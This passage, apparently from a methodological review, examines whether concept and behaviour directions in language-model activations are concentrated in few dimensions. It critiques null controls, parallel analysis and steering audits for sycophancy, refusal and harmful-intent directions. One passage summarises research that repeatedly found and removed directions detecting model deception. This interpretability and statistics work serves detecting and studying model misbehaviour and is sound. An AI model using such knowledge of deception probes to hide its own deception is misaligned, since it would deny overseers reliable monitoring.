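If concepts had an independent 50% chance of beating random directions in each model, they would do so in 13 or more of the 17 models about 2.5% of the time. But nine of the 13 are Qwen models, which probably share much of their training data and design. By family, concepts beat random directions in Qwen, Gemma, SmolLM2 and JetMoE, but not in Llama 3.2, Mistral or OLMoE. Four of seven families is weak support for a general law of transformers, although the effect in Qwen looks real.

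The most extreme scores are also hard to reconcile with a spread-out signal. A spectral centre of mass that rounds to 1.000 means that half of the concept direction's squared length lies in directions that together hold at most 0.05% of the variance. In SmolLM2, the lowest-variance tenth of the directions holds at least 1.5%, so half of a typical concept direction's squared length must fit into fewer than 205 of the 2,048 directions, and perhaps far fewer. A signal can therefore avoid the high-variance directions and still be concentrated. One possible cause of the extreme scores is an outlier coordinate that the unembedding mostly ignores.

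### Whether subtraction creates the pattern

A difference of means could produce tail-heavy directions by itself. Suppose two matched words have activations (40, 6, 1) and (40, 6, −1), where the first two coordinates vary widely across words but hardly at all within a matched pair. The difference is (0, 0, 2), because subtraction cancels whatever the two words share. If words matched for grammar and frequency share most of the high-variance part of their activations, their difference will lie mostly in the tail, even if it has nothing to do with the concept.

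Acharya and colleagues tested this explanation with two methods that don't subtract. In the first, they used sparse autoencoders and took the output directions of the features that responded most differently to the two sides of a concept. Mean Gini deviations ranged from −0.193 in Llama 3.1 8B to −0.276 in Gemma 2 9B. In the second, they trained linear probes to separate the two sides and took the probes' weight vectors, which had Gini deviations of −0.167 in Llama 3.2 3B and −0.185 in Qwen2.5 3B. They excluded a third set of probes, in Gemma 2 9B, which performed at about chance.

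They conclude that subtraction isn't responsible. But they again compare the scores with zero, and all the scores fall within the range for random directions. In Qwen2.5 3B, where we can compare directly, random directions scored −0.175, the difference of means −0.272 and the probe −0.185, so nearly all of the excess over chance disappeared when they stopped subtracting. Their probes used a penalty on large weights, which favours high-variance directions and may have hidden part of a real effect. Still, the artefact remains a possible explanation. Randomly swapping the two members of each pair before averaging would help test this, because it keeps the matching but removes the concept.

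The vocabulary shows the opposite pattern. Differences between the output vectors of paired words had a mean Gini deviation of about +0.07 in four models, while random pairs of tokens had about −0.10. Directions computed from activations scored −0.009 at the embedding layer, −0.171 after the first block and −0.295 halfway through the network. Acharya and colleagues describe this as a rotation of meaning into the tail. But if random directions average about −0.20, the first block only moves concepts from well above chance to about chance, and only later blocks move them below it.

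### From words to behaviours

Even if the pattern is real, it was measured for contrasts such as singular and plural, mostly in base models without chat training. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether it extends to abstract concepts such as honesty. The pattern is also compatible with one-dimensional behaviours, because the study defines each concept as a single direction. If an activation's component along $v$ is always close to +1 with a behaviour and −1 without it, that component alone is enough to identify the behaviour perfectly, even if other components vary by hundreds.

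The evidence on actual behaviours is mixed. Buchan's sycophancy direction had a third of its squared length in the top 20 principal components of the activations, so it leaned towards high variance. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) reports that, in six small models with $d$ around 1,000, an angle-based detector separated harmful requests best when it used only the ten dimensions of highest variance, and became steadily worse as more were added. This shows that the high-variance dimensions were useful, but it does not rule out useful information in the others. The detector has no training step that could reduce the weight of noisy dimensions, so adding them can lower its accuracy even if some are informative.

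There are also signs that models use directions with small singular values. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) calls the 5% of unembedding directions with the smallest singular values "dark", and finds that some feed-forward components can write mostly into them. A signal in these directions has little direct effect on the next token, so it could carry information to later layers without disturbing the output. *HARP* (2025) looks for hallucinations in unembedding directions whose singular values are close to zero.

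If the tail has little direct effect on output, steering there might also do less damage. Acharya and colleagues split each concept direction into its parts in the top and bottom tenths of the eigenvectors and added each part at four middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 4.8% and the low-variance part by 1.8%. They discarded 17 of 30 combinations of model and strength because at least one part had raised perplexity more than elevenfold, a cutoff they chose after running the experiment. All seven significant differences among the remaining 13 favoured the low-variance part. However, they did not establish that this part still changes the concept as strongly, so it may do less damage only because its effects are weaker overall.

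Their best evidence that information is spread out comes from classifiers they trained to identify parts of speech from the top or bottom tenth of the eigenvectors in eight models. The top tenth held at least ten times as much variance as the bottom tenth, but its classifiers were only 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points more accurate in six models and were less accurate in both Qwen 2.5 models. Classifiers using either tenth were well below the 78 to 86% accuracy of those using the full activation.

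### Spread over coordinates or over directions

Much of the evidence that behaviours are spread out concerns individual coordinates. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trained sycophancy probes on Gemma 2 models and found that the weights on raw residual-stream coordinates were all small. Probes on sparse-autoencoder features had large weights on a few features and almost no weight on the rest. As in the toy model, how spread out a signal looks depends on the choice of coordinates, and a probe's weights define a single direction in either case.

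*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found that a probe on a random 20% of the neurons in one layer of an image model came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe on the whole layer. Even a one-dimensional signal can produce this redundancy, as in the earlier example of a signal spread evenly over 768 coordinates.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) found that 30 to 36% of residual-stream coordinates in every layer tested rise or fall steadily as the model's responses go from rejecting a user's claim to accepting it. The paper takes this as a sign that the signal is distributed across the middle and late layers. But if the count used three levels, as the paper's probe does (reject, neutral and sycophantic), chance would give about one third, because two of the six possible orderings of three averages steadily rise or fall. The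 probe's accuracy of about 95% or more shows that these layers contain the information, but the coordinate count adds no further evidence.

Two other results bear more closely on the claim because they concern directions. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly found a direction that detected deception, removed it and looked for another. It found about 20 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in larger ones. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that different forms of sycophancy share one dominant direction and differ in lower-variance components. Adding eight directions reproduced most of the behavioural shift, up to 98% for one form, but removing them from sycophantic runs changed behaviour by less than 7%. The paper attributes this to redundancy, meaning that a small subspace can be enough to produce the behaviour even though the model has other ways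 of representing it. Redundancy would explain why experiments that add directions support the one-direction view while experiments that remove them support the distributed view.

### How many dimensions a text needs

A more direct approach is to restrict the whole model to $k$ dimensions and find how large $k$ must be for it to work normally. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) did this with 10 million activations from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, setting the activations to zero and then restoring their components from largest to smallest. Recovering 99% of the lost performance took 96.9% of the residual stream's dimensions (nearly 4,000), but only 39.1% of the dimensions in the attention block's output.

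Wang, Ge and colleagues also report an effective rank of around 90% of $d$ for the residual stream, which seems to contradict the far smaller effective dimensions in earlier sections. Much of the difference arises because they compute entropy from singular values rather than their squares, which gives small components more weight. For eigenvalues of 6, 2, 1 and 1, this gives an effective rank of 3.71 instead of 2.97. They also exclude activations with extreme norms, which would otherwise dominate the calculation.

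*Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (tailcalled, 2024) reports an informal experiment on the same question for single texts. tailcalled took a short passage about the meaning of life, stacked the activations from every layer and token into one matrix, and used a singular value decomposition to rank its directions by size. tailcalled then restricted each layer's additions to the residual stream to the top $n$ directions, and looked for the smallest $n$ at which the model predicted the passage as well as it did without the restriction. The smallest $n$ was 1,886 of 4,096. Text generated within that subspace stayed on topic, but its grammar was poor.

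Several features of the method affect this number. The matrix has one row per layer per token, so with 32 layers a 50-token text can't span more than 1,600 dimensions, regardless of the model. Pooling the layers inflates the count if they use different subspaces, since 32 layers with 60 dimensions each could together span 1,920. Ordering directions by size also inflates it, because an important low-variance direction is counted only after hundreds of larger, less useful ones. tailcalled raises the last two issues and calls the work a kind of null result.

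The next step was to compare the subspaces of four texts, which used 64% of the dimensions on average. Two random subspaces with $n_1$ and $n_2$ dimensions have an expected overlap of

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{d},$$

and this predicted the measured overlaps to within about 1%. tailcalled found it surprising that texts in the same language should share no more than chance.

But the test would miss a great deal of shared structure. Two random subspaces of 2,600 dimensions overlap by about 1,650. If both include the same 100 directions and are otherwise random, the overlap is $100 + 2500^2/3996$, or about 1,664, which is less than 1% higher. The test could therefore have missed 100 directions common to all English text, or to all refusals.

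A larger run with 1,291 texts does show structure. tailcalled estimated how many texts used each direction, and the counts ranged from about 625, roughly half the texts, to nearly all 1,291. If each text had picked its subspace at random, nearly all the counts would fall within about 36 of their average, according to random-matrix theory. tailcalled takes the minimum of about 625 as evidence that the model has no dimensions reserved for one domain. That evidence is limited because the model wrote the texts without a prompt and most were mathematics exercises.

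These experiments support the claim that a language model needs a large part of its residual stream to predict text as well as usual. They don't show how many dimensions a behaviour needs, because predicting even a short passage also depends on grammar, vocabulary and topic. To test a behaviour such as refusal, researchers could restrict only the difference between the activations on paired prompts to $k$ dimensions, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and find the smallest $k$ at which the model still refuses one prompt and answers the other.

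## Does the score exceed what chance would give?

A null control repeats a measurement on data or directions from which the researcher has removed the claimed structure. Each way of removing it leaves other things in place, so the same score can be two hundred times higher than one null predicts and lower than another predicts. These are the main choices for geometric scores:

| Null | How to build it | What it holds fixed | Hypothesis it can reject |
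|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic directions | Draw $d$ independent Gaussian numbers and divide by the vector's length | The number of dimensions | The direction is equally likely to point anywhere |
| Covariance-matched directions | Draw random directions that vary as ordinary activations do | The anisotropy of activations | The direction follows the ordinary spread of activations |
| Matched spectrum | Keep the true eigenvalues and give them random eigenvectors | How unevenly directions share the variance | The result depends only on the eigenvalues |
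| Permuted labels | Shuffle which activations count as showing the behaviour | The activations | The activations carry no information about the behaviour |
| Unrelated contrast | Compute a direction in the same way from other text, with as many pairs and a similar length | The method, the sample size and the anisotropy | Any contrast would score as high |
| Untrained network | Analyse the same text with the same architecture and random weights | The text and the architecture | The structure doesn't depend on training |

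### Random directions with and without anisotropy

Isotropic directions are the easiest null to beat. Their chance values, such as $k/d$, are too low because sampling error alone is larger along the directions in which activations vary most.

A covariance-matched null takes this into account. To build one, collect $N$ ordinary activations, subtract their average from each, and add them up with random weights:

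$$u = X^\top g,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the centred activations and $g$ holds $N$ independent Gaussian numbers. Dividing $u$ by its length gives one null direction.

Suppose that ten principal components hold 60% of the variance of ordinary activations in 4,096 dimensions, and that a behavioural direction has 50% of its squared length in those ten. An isotropic direction would have 10/4,096, or 0.24%, so the behavioural direction has about 200 times the chance value. A covariance-matched direction would have roughly 60%, so the behavioural direction is slightly less concentrated in the top ten than this second null predicts. If the ten components have equal variance and the remaining variance is spread thinly, 76% of covariance-matched directions have more than half of their squared length in the top ten, and the behavioural direction would need about 73% to exceed 95% of them.

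This null comes from neuroscience. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed and colleagues (2016) recorded neurons in two monkeys as they prepared and then made reaching movements. The ten directions in which activity varied most during preparation hardly overlapped with the ten in which it varied most during movement. Isotropic random subspaces would also have overlapped little, so comparing the data with them would have shown almost nothing. Instead, the researchers drew 10,000 random subspaces according to the data's covariance, and these overlapped more than the real ones did. The same null can therefore show either that a signal favours the high-variance directions or that it avoids them.

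Failing to remove the average activation can spoil a covariance-matched null. Activations lie in a narrow cone, so a random activation points mostly along the cone's axis unless the average is subtracted. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) criticises an earlier baseline that used the direction from the activation under study to a random one, because that direction contains the negative of the activation under study. The paper instead uses the difference between two random activations, which cancels the average.

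The choice of text used to estimate the covariance also matters. If half of the texts show the behaviour, and the mean activations of the two halves differ by $m$, that difference adds a variance of $\lVert m \rVert^2/4$ along $m$. The null then includes part of the signal it should exclude. It is safer to estimate the covariance from ordinary text, or from the scatter within each half.

For a single direction, the matched-spectrum null is no stricter than the isotropic null, because rotating the eigenvectors at random is equivalent to rotating the direction at random. The direction's share of squared length in the top ten eigenvectors therefore has the same distribution under both nulls. The matched-spectrum null also can't test the participation ratio, which stays the same because the eigenvalues don't change. Acharya and colleagues used this null appropriately, to test a procedure that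 rescales the whole space.

### Permuted labels test for a signal, not for concentration

If a probe trained on the true labels is more accurate than nearly all probes trained on shuffled labels, the activations carry some information about the behaviour. This test doesn't show where that information is, because a probe can pass it just as clearly when the signal is spread evenly over 768 coordinates as when it is in a single coordinate.

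Some concentration scores don't change when the labels are permuted. For paired contrasts, permuting the labels means reversing the sign of randomly chosen contrasts, which *SteerCheck* (2026) does to create one of its sets of control directions. Replacing $\Delta_i$ with $-\Delta_i$ leaves $\Delta_i \Delta_i^\top$ the same, so the uncentred singular values are identical in every draw. A permutation test of their participation ratio would always give $p = 1$, however concentrated the contrasts were.

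Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, asked models to play 75 social roles, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank, and computed the difference of means between the large-scale and small-scale roles. In Qwen3-8B, this axis had a cosine similarity of 0.972 with the first principal component of the 75 role vectors, and that component held 52.6% of the variance. Permuting the role labels can't test the 52.6%, because it is the same whatever the labels are. That percentage also depends on the choice of roles, which the researchers picked to span this range of scale, so scale would naturally be a large part of how they differ.

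The similarity of 0.972 depends on the labels, and permutation tests supported it. But comparing it with the isotropic value of about 0.016 overstates how surprising it is. The first component holds about half the variance, so a random direction with the role vectors' own covariance would typically have a similarity of around 0.6 with that component. The observed value is well above that too, so the alignment is probably real.

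The same study shows why a null has to repeat the whole analysis. Qin and colleagues tested how well the axis ranks the roles. The result was significant when they shuffled the labels but kept the observed axis fixed, and not significant when they built a new axis from the shuffled labels in every draw. With 75 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a difference of means will separate almost any two groups of roles, because it is computed from those same roles. Even an axis built from meaningless labels will therefore appear to rank its roles correctly.

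Permuted labels do have one use in measuring concentration. A difference of means computed from them consists only of sampling error, and its covariance is roughly that of the activations. The share of its squared length that lies in the top components is therefore a covariance-matched reference for the real direction's share, and it takes little compute to calculate.

### Unrelated contrasts and untrained networks

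Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, built control directions from real text. Each was the average of 30 activation differences between randomly paired five-token web texts. They call this their most stringent baseline, because it matches a contrastive direction in everything except a shared concept. The averages have the same covariance as the activations, apart from scale, so this is another way to build a covariance-matched null.

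In their experiment, the choice of baseline made little difference. They pushed activations along pairs of directions and fitted an exponent that exceeds 2 if the model is more sensitive to the two directions separately than to mixtures of them. The average exponent was 2.42 for contrasts such as gender and verb tense, 2.05 for the random differences, and 2.03 for both isotropic directions and top principal components. The fit corrects for how sensitive the model is along each direction, which may be why anisotropy had little effect. A share of squared length has no such correction, so the choice of baseline can determine the result when that is the score.

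Random pairs have no concept in common, so comparing a behavioural direction with them tests only whether it is more concentrated than noise. To test whether it is more concentrated than other meaningful directions, researchers need a set of unrelated contrasts, such as past versus present tense or formal versus informal writing. Without these, a finding that sycophancy is low-dimensional may only reflect a property shared by all consistent differences between texts.

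The unrelated contrasts should have the same number of pairs as the behavioural contrast and a difference of means of similar length. Suppose the true difference of means is 10 units long for the behaviour and 2 units long for an unrelated contrast, and sampling error adds 2 units at right angles to each. Error makes up 4% of the squared length of the behavioural estimate and half of the squared length of the unrelated one. Rescaling both estimates to length 1 doesn't change those proportions.

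An untrained network shows how much structure comes from the text and the architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes trained to detect the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT with probes trained the same way on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but on no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks. When the probes were trained to detect parts of speech, only the results on the middle layers were distinguishable.

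The trained model may still contain the information, much of which is already in the individual words and survives a pass through random layers. A test on place names separated the contribution of the word vectors from that of the transformer blocks by randomising only the blocks of Pythia-160m and keeping its trained word vectors. A linear probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. A probe on the last layer of the randomised network explained about 38%, and probes on the trained network's final layers did clearly better than those on the randomised ones.

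An untrained network is an especially useful control for a behaviour like refusal because it can't refuse anything. Any difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests must come from the wording of the requests. If that difference is as concentrated as the trained model's, the score probably reflects the prompts more than the behaviour.

### Parallel analysis and the noise edge

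For the claim that contrasts span few directions, we need to know how large an eigenvalue can be by chance. The answer is surprisingly large when there are fewer contrasts than dimensions. If $n$ contrasts contain only independent noise with variance $s^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates, the nonzero eigenvalues of $D^\top D/n$ lie approximately between

$$s^2\left(1 - \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad s^2\left(1 + \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2.$$

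Random-matrix theory gives an upper limit for the eigenvalues that noise alone produces, called the noise edge. With 200 contrasts of unit-variance noise in 4,096 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue is about 30 and the smallest nonzero one about 12, even though the true variance is 1 in every direction. The common rule of thumb of keeping every component with an eigenvalue above 1 would therefore keep all 200.

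The number of components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance can also grow with the number of samples. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in one layer of Qwen3.5-4B, reaching 90% took 79 components with 10 samples and 363 with 500. In one layer of Gemma-3-4B-IT, the count for 90% stayed at 4 or 5 as the sample grew, but the count for 99% rose from 104 to 688, so the subspace's apparent stability depended on the threshold. Such counts therefore need a null with the same number of samples.

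Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, finds the chance level by simulation. It generates data with the same variances as the original but no correlations, and records the eigenvalues (*Deterministic parallel analysis*, 2017). Starting with the largest, the researcher compares each eigenvalue of the real data with the simulated eigenvalue of the same rank, and keeps components until one fails to exceed it. Horn used the average of the simulated values as the threshold, while later versions often use the 95th percentile. The widely used version in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) shuffles the entries within each column separately instead of simulating Gaussian data. This preserves each column's distribution, including its outliers, but destroys the correlations between columns.

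*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used this method to estimate how many underlying abilities explain AI models' benchmark scores. With six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, so the rule of thumb would have kept a second ability. But the second eigenvalue exceeded 1.92 in 5% of 10,000 shuffled versions of the data, so 1.49 was within the range expected by chance.

Paired contrasts need a modified version, because shuffling within columns leaves each column's average unchanged. A behavioural direction is a shift common to all the contrasts, so it remains in every shuffled copy. For the toy contrasts (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 4, 4, 4), one shuffle gives (2, 4, 2, 4) and (4, 2, 4, 2). The direction (½, ½, ½, ½) still holds 90% of their squared length, down from 100%. In an uncentred analysis, most of the behaviour would therefore look like chance. The modified version reverses the sign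 of each entry at random, which removes the common shift as well as the correlations.

A second difficulty is that real activations are correlated whether or not a behaviour is present. Parallel analysis tests whether coordinates vary independently, which is already known to be false for language models, so components for topic and length would pass the test too. A better comparison is with the eigenvalues of contrasts between randomly paired texts, which contain these ordinary correlations but no consistent behavioural difference.

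Strong components can also hide weaker ones. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) notes that existing versions of parallel analysis are sensitive to large signals, a problem known as shadowing. Shuffling turns a large component into apparent noise, which raises the threshold for every later component. In a language model, one massive activation could hide a behaviour's components in this way. Removing each component once it passes and then repeating the analysis reduces the problem.

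A perfectly one-dimensional signal can fail the test. If every contrast contains the same shift of $\delta$ noise standard deviations, its eigenvalue rises above the noise edge only when $\delta^2 > \sqrt{d/n}$. With 200 contrasts in 4,096 dimensions, this requires a shift of more than 2.1 standard deviations. A test that reverses the signs of whole contrasts and compares the length of their average before and after would almost always detect a shift of 1.4. For shifts between 1.4 and 2.1, a researcher can therefore be confident that the signal exists, but the eigenvalues won't show that it is concentrated.

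### A protocol for testing a concentration score

1. **Fix the claim.** Before looking at the results, write down which of the four claims is at issue, the score that measures it and the null that would embarrass it most. For a share of squared length, this will usually be a covariance-matched null.

2. **Split the data.** Use one part of the pairs to choose the layer, the token position and $k$, and compute the score on the rest. Keep pairs written from the same template together, or near-copies will end up on both sides.

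3. **Repeat every choice inside every null draw.** If the real analysis picked the best of 32 layers, each null draw must pick its own best of 32. With independent layers, the best would pass a 5% test by chance 81% of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure is lower, but it is still far above 5%. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) handles a search over many features in this way, by comparing the observed maximum with a distribution of maxima.

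4. **Compute the p-value.** With $B$ null draws,

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{exceedances}}{B + 1},$$

   where an exceedance is a draw that scores at least as high as the real data. If 12 of 999 draws do so, $p$ is 13/1,000, or 0.013. For a claim that the score is unusually low, such as a small participation ratio, count the draws that score at least as low.

5. **Correct for multiple tests.** The simplest method, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Forty tests then require $p \le 0.00125$, which is impossible with fewer than 799 draws.

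6. **Report the effect size.** Give the observed score, the average null score and the range of the null, in the score's own units. A p-value can't distinguish a direction with 75% of its squared length in ten components from one with 95%, if both beat every draw.

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the real data as one of the possible draws. This keeps the false-positive rate at or below the stated level for any $B$, so even 20 untrained networks are enough for a valid test, though the p-value can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) uses a covariance-matched null with 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces, but defines $p$ as the fraction of more extreme draws without adding 1. The p-value can therefore be zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

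If the data allow only a few distinct relabellings, taking more draws can't lower the smallest possible $p$. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) tested whether four directions fell into two pairs. Four directions can be paired in three ways, so $p$ can't fall below about a third. $p$ was at that minimum in all four models, with large effect sizes of 1.7 to 1.9 standard deviations. The paper sensibly relies on the size and consistency of the effect rather than on significance.

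*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* used the raw difference as its effect size because dividing each difference by its standard deviation made the scores look larger under random labels than under real ones. Noise dominated the standard deviation when the labels were random.

The draws must also preserve any dependence in the data. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) compares two kinds of subspace by randomly flipping the signs of paired differences 10,000 times, with one difference for each layer of each model. Neighbouring layers of a model contain much the same information, so treating them as independent probably makes the p-values too small. Flipping the signs for all of a model's layers together would avoid this, but it would take more models to reach a small p-value.

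Data collected in sequence can concentrate in a few dimensions even when no direction is special. A long random walk in a very high-dimensional space has about 61% of its variance in its first principal component. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) reports 68 to 83% in the first component of the attention weights of small transformers as they learned modular arithmetic. These shares are far above what an isotropic null would give, but much closer to the random walk's 61%. Xu tested them against a random-walk null, and they were still at least 5 standard deviations above it. Activations collected over successive tokens or training checkpoints need the same kind of null.

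### The "states of mind" study

*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) used several of these controls. Zhao wrote 636 short sentences and scored each from −5 (despair and self-blame) to 5 (compassion and peace), then represented them with four sentence-embedding models and with layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights, predicted the scores well from all five representations. For Qwen2.5, it explained 78% of the variation on held-out sentences.

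Zhao shuffled the scores 200 times and refitted the probes each time. Both the real scores and the seven ordered categories into which Zhao sorted the sentences beat every shuffle in all five representations. All ten tests therefore gave the smallest possible p-value, 1/201, or 0.00498. Bonferroni's threshold for ten tests is 0.005, so they only just pass, and an eleventh test would have made them all fail. The margin is narrow only because Zhao used so few shuffles. Zhao also chose layer 24 after a preliminary sweep, partly on how well each layer predicted the scores, and the shuffles didn't repeat that choice. But choosing among layers could hardly raise a chance result to 78%, so the sentences' scores can be read from the activations.

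The evidence on concentration is weaker. Zhao measured the share of total variance along each learned direction and compared it with the shares along 500 random directions. The learned directions held 1.63 to 4.82%, in every case more than any of the 500 random directions. The average share for random directions ranged from 0.049 to 0.259%. These two endpoints match $1/d$ for $d = 2{,}048$ and $d = 384$, as we would expect from isotropic directions.

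A covariance-matched null would be much harder to beat, because the share of variance along its directions averages roughly

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}},$$

where PR is the participation ratio of the activations. The last column of the table gives the participation ratio above which each learned direction would beat that average.

| Representation | $d$ | Share along learned direction | Multiple of isotropic average | Participation ratio needed |
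|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 384 | 1.63% | 6 | 61 |
| MPNet | 768 | 2.07% | 16 | 48 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 1,024 | 2.94% | 30 | 34 |
| BGE-large | 1,024 | 3.59% | 37 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 24 | 2,048 | 4.82% | 99 | 21 |

These values are demanding but not impossible. If the effective dimension of Qwen2.5's layer 24 is about ten, as in the middle of Oskin's small model, covariance-matched directions would account for about 10% of the variance on average, twice as much as the learned direction. If the effective dimension is seventy, as at the end of that model, they would account for 1.4%, less than a third as much as the learned direction.

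Zhao's other control gives some reassurance. Directions learned from shuffled scores held more variance than random ones but substantially less than the real ones. However, the shuffled-score directions probably hold less variance than covariance-matched ones would, because a ridge regression fitted to noise partly divides by variance and so tends to give less weight to the highest-variance directions.

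Zhao also removed the learned direction from the activations and fitted the probes again. In Qwen2.5 the explained variation fell from 78% to 27%, while removing a direction learned from shuffled scores left it at 78%. That control is easy to pass, since the shuffled direction is only one of 2,048 and has no particular relation to the real scores. The description also suggests that Zhao fitted the learned direction to all 636 sentences, including the test sentences. If so, the fall may be exaggerated. After the removal, 26 to 50% of the variation was still predictable across the five representations, so the signal isn't confined to one direction.

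A covariance-matched null is the most important one to add, and Zhao could compute it from the existing activations. Ideally, the covariance should come from ordinary text, because sentences written to range from despair to peace will vary a lot along that scale, which inflates the share of variance along the learned direction. Untrained networks would be a useful second null, because simple counts of words and word pairs explained 44% of the variation in scores, and BERT's sentiment probes failed when compared with untrained networks. As a third null, Zhao could score the same sentences for something unrelated, such as formality, and measure the variance along that direction. If the formality direction also held 2 to 5% of the variance, the learned direction would be real but no more prominent than others.

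## Do random directions change behaviour as much?

Adding any long enough vector to the residual stream changes what a model writes, so successful steering is evidence about a behavioural direction only if other directions have smaller effects at the same strength. Most researchers compare against random vectors of the same length. Two larger studies from 2026 used stricter controls and seem to disagree about whether steering effects are specific to the direction.

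### Equal length is not equal dose

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers amplify some directions and barely respond to others. A better measure of an intervention's strength than vector length is how far it shifts the model's predictions on text unrelated to the behaviour. This shift is usually measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the original probabilities to the steered ones, weighted by the original probabilities.

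Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive this divergence for small steps. Let $\lambda$ be the final-layer activation and $\gamma(w)$ the output vector of token $w$. The log-probability of $w$ is $\gamma(w)\cdot\lambda - \log Z(\lambda)$, where $Z(\lambda) = \sum_w e^{\gamma(w)\cdot\lambda}$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If steering moves $\lambda$ by $\Delta\lambda$, the divergence is

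$$\log Z(\lambda + \Delta\lambda) - \log Z(\lambda) - \bar\gamma\cdot\Delta\lambda,$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the average output vector under the original prediction. The gradient of $\log Z$ is also $\bar\gamma$, so the first-order terms cancel. What remains is $\tfrac12\,\Delta\lambda^\top H\,\Delta\lambda$, where $H$ is the covariance of the output vectors under the original prediction. Adding $cv$ at an earlier layer moves $\lambda$ by about $cJv$, where the Jacobian $J$ describes how small changes pass through the remaining layers. The divergence $\kappa$ is therefore

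$$\kappa \approx \tfrac12\,c^2\,v^\top F v, \qquad F = J^\top H J.$$

$F$ is the Fisher matrix, pulled back to the layer where the researcher steers. Suppose $v^\top F v$ is 0.002 for a behavioural direction and 0.00002 for a random one. At a strength of 10, the behavioural direction gives a divergence of 0.1 and the random one gives 0.001. The random direction needs a strength of 100 to disturb the model as much, so comparing the two at equal strength would be biased towards the behavioural direction.

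The same relation shows what a comparison at equal divergence measures. A small step changes a behaviour score $s$ by about $c\,v\cdot\nabla s$. Substituting for $c$ gives

$$\Delta s \approx \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{v\cdot\nabla s}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}},$$

which is the direction's effect on the behaviour relative to how much it disturbs everything else.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested how much the unevenness of $F$ matters by steering models to change verb forms, such as "run" to "runs". For the same change in verb form, steering that treated all directions alike disturbed unrelated predictions more than steering that used $F$, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama 3 8B and 2.5 in Qwen3 8B.

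Another option is to set the strength as a fraction of the residual stream's length, as *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) does. This helps when comparing models or layers whose activations differ in length, but not when comparing two directions in the same layer, because it gives them equal lengths again.

### The SteerCheck audit

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan matched divergence to audit an ordinary difference-of-means direction for anti-sycophancy in layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They measured its effect on 128 forced-choice questions as the change in the gap between the model's scores for the two answers.

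They compared it with 320 directions from each of three families: isotropic directions, random directions within the top eight principal components of the activations, and sign-randomised directions, which they built by randomly flipping the sign of each paired contrast before averaging. They set each direction's strength so that the divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the direction's effect on the behaviour.

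To pass the preregistered test, the direction had to beat all three families at a threshold of 0.01 after Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by three and the next by two. No direction could have passed in an earlier run with 100 draws per family, because the smallest possible adjusted p-value was 3/101, or about 0.030.

The tested direction had an average effect of 4.23:

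| Null family | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that beat the direction | Adjusted p | Standard deviation of cosine with the direction | Draws with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The direction beat the first two families but narrowly missed the threshold against the third. Four sign-randomised draws beat it, and it would have passed if only two had.

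The second part of the full test covered the questions on which steering worked worst. The seventh-smallest of the 128 effects was −1.5, so steering moved at least seven answers substantially the wrong way. The direction failed against all three families on this measure. Luo and colleagues had no estimate of how often a good direction would pass this part, so the failure is only weak evidence against the direction.

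Random isotropic directions had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the tested direction's effect. A random direction and its negative are equally likely, so any effect that reverses with the direction should average to zero. The 1.12 therefore probably comes from effects that don't reverse, such as general disruption that weakens whichever answer the model would otherwise have given.

We can't simply subtract the 1.12 from the tested direction's effect of 4.23, though, because general disruption explains little of that effect. The exact negative of the direction had an effect of −3.90, so almost all of the effect reverses with the direction. The part that doesn't reverse is the average of the two effects, 0.17.

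### Why sign-randomised directions resemble the original

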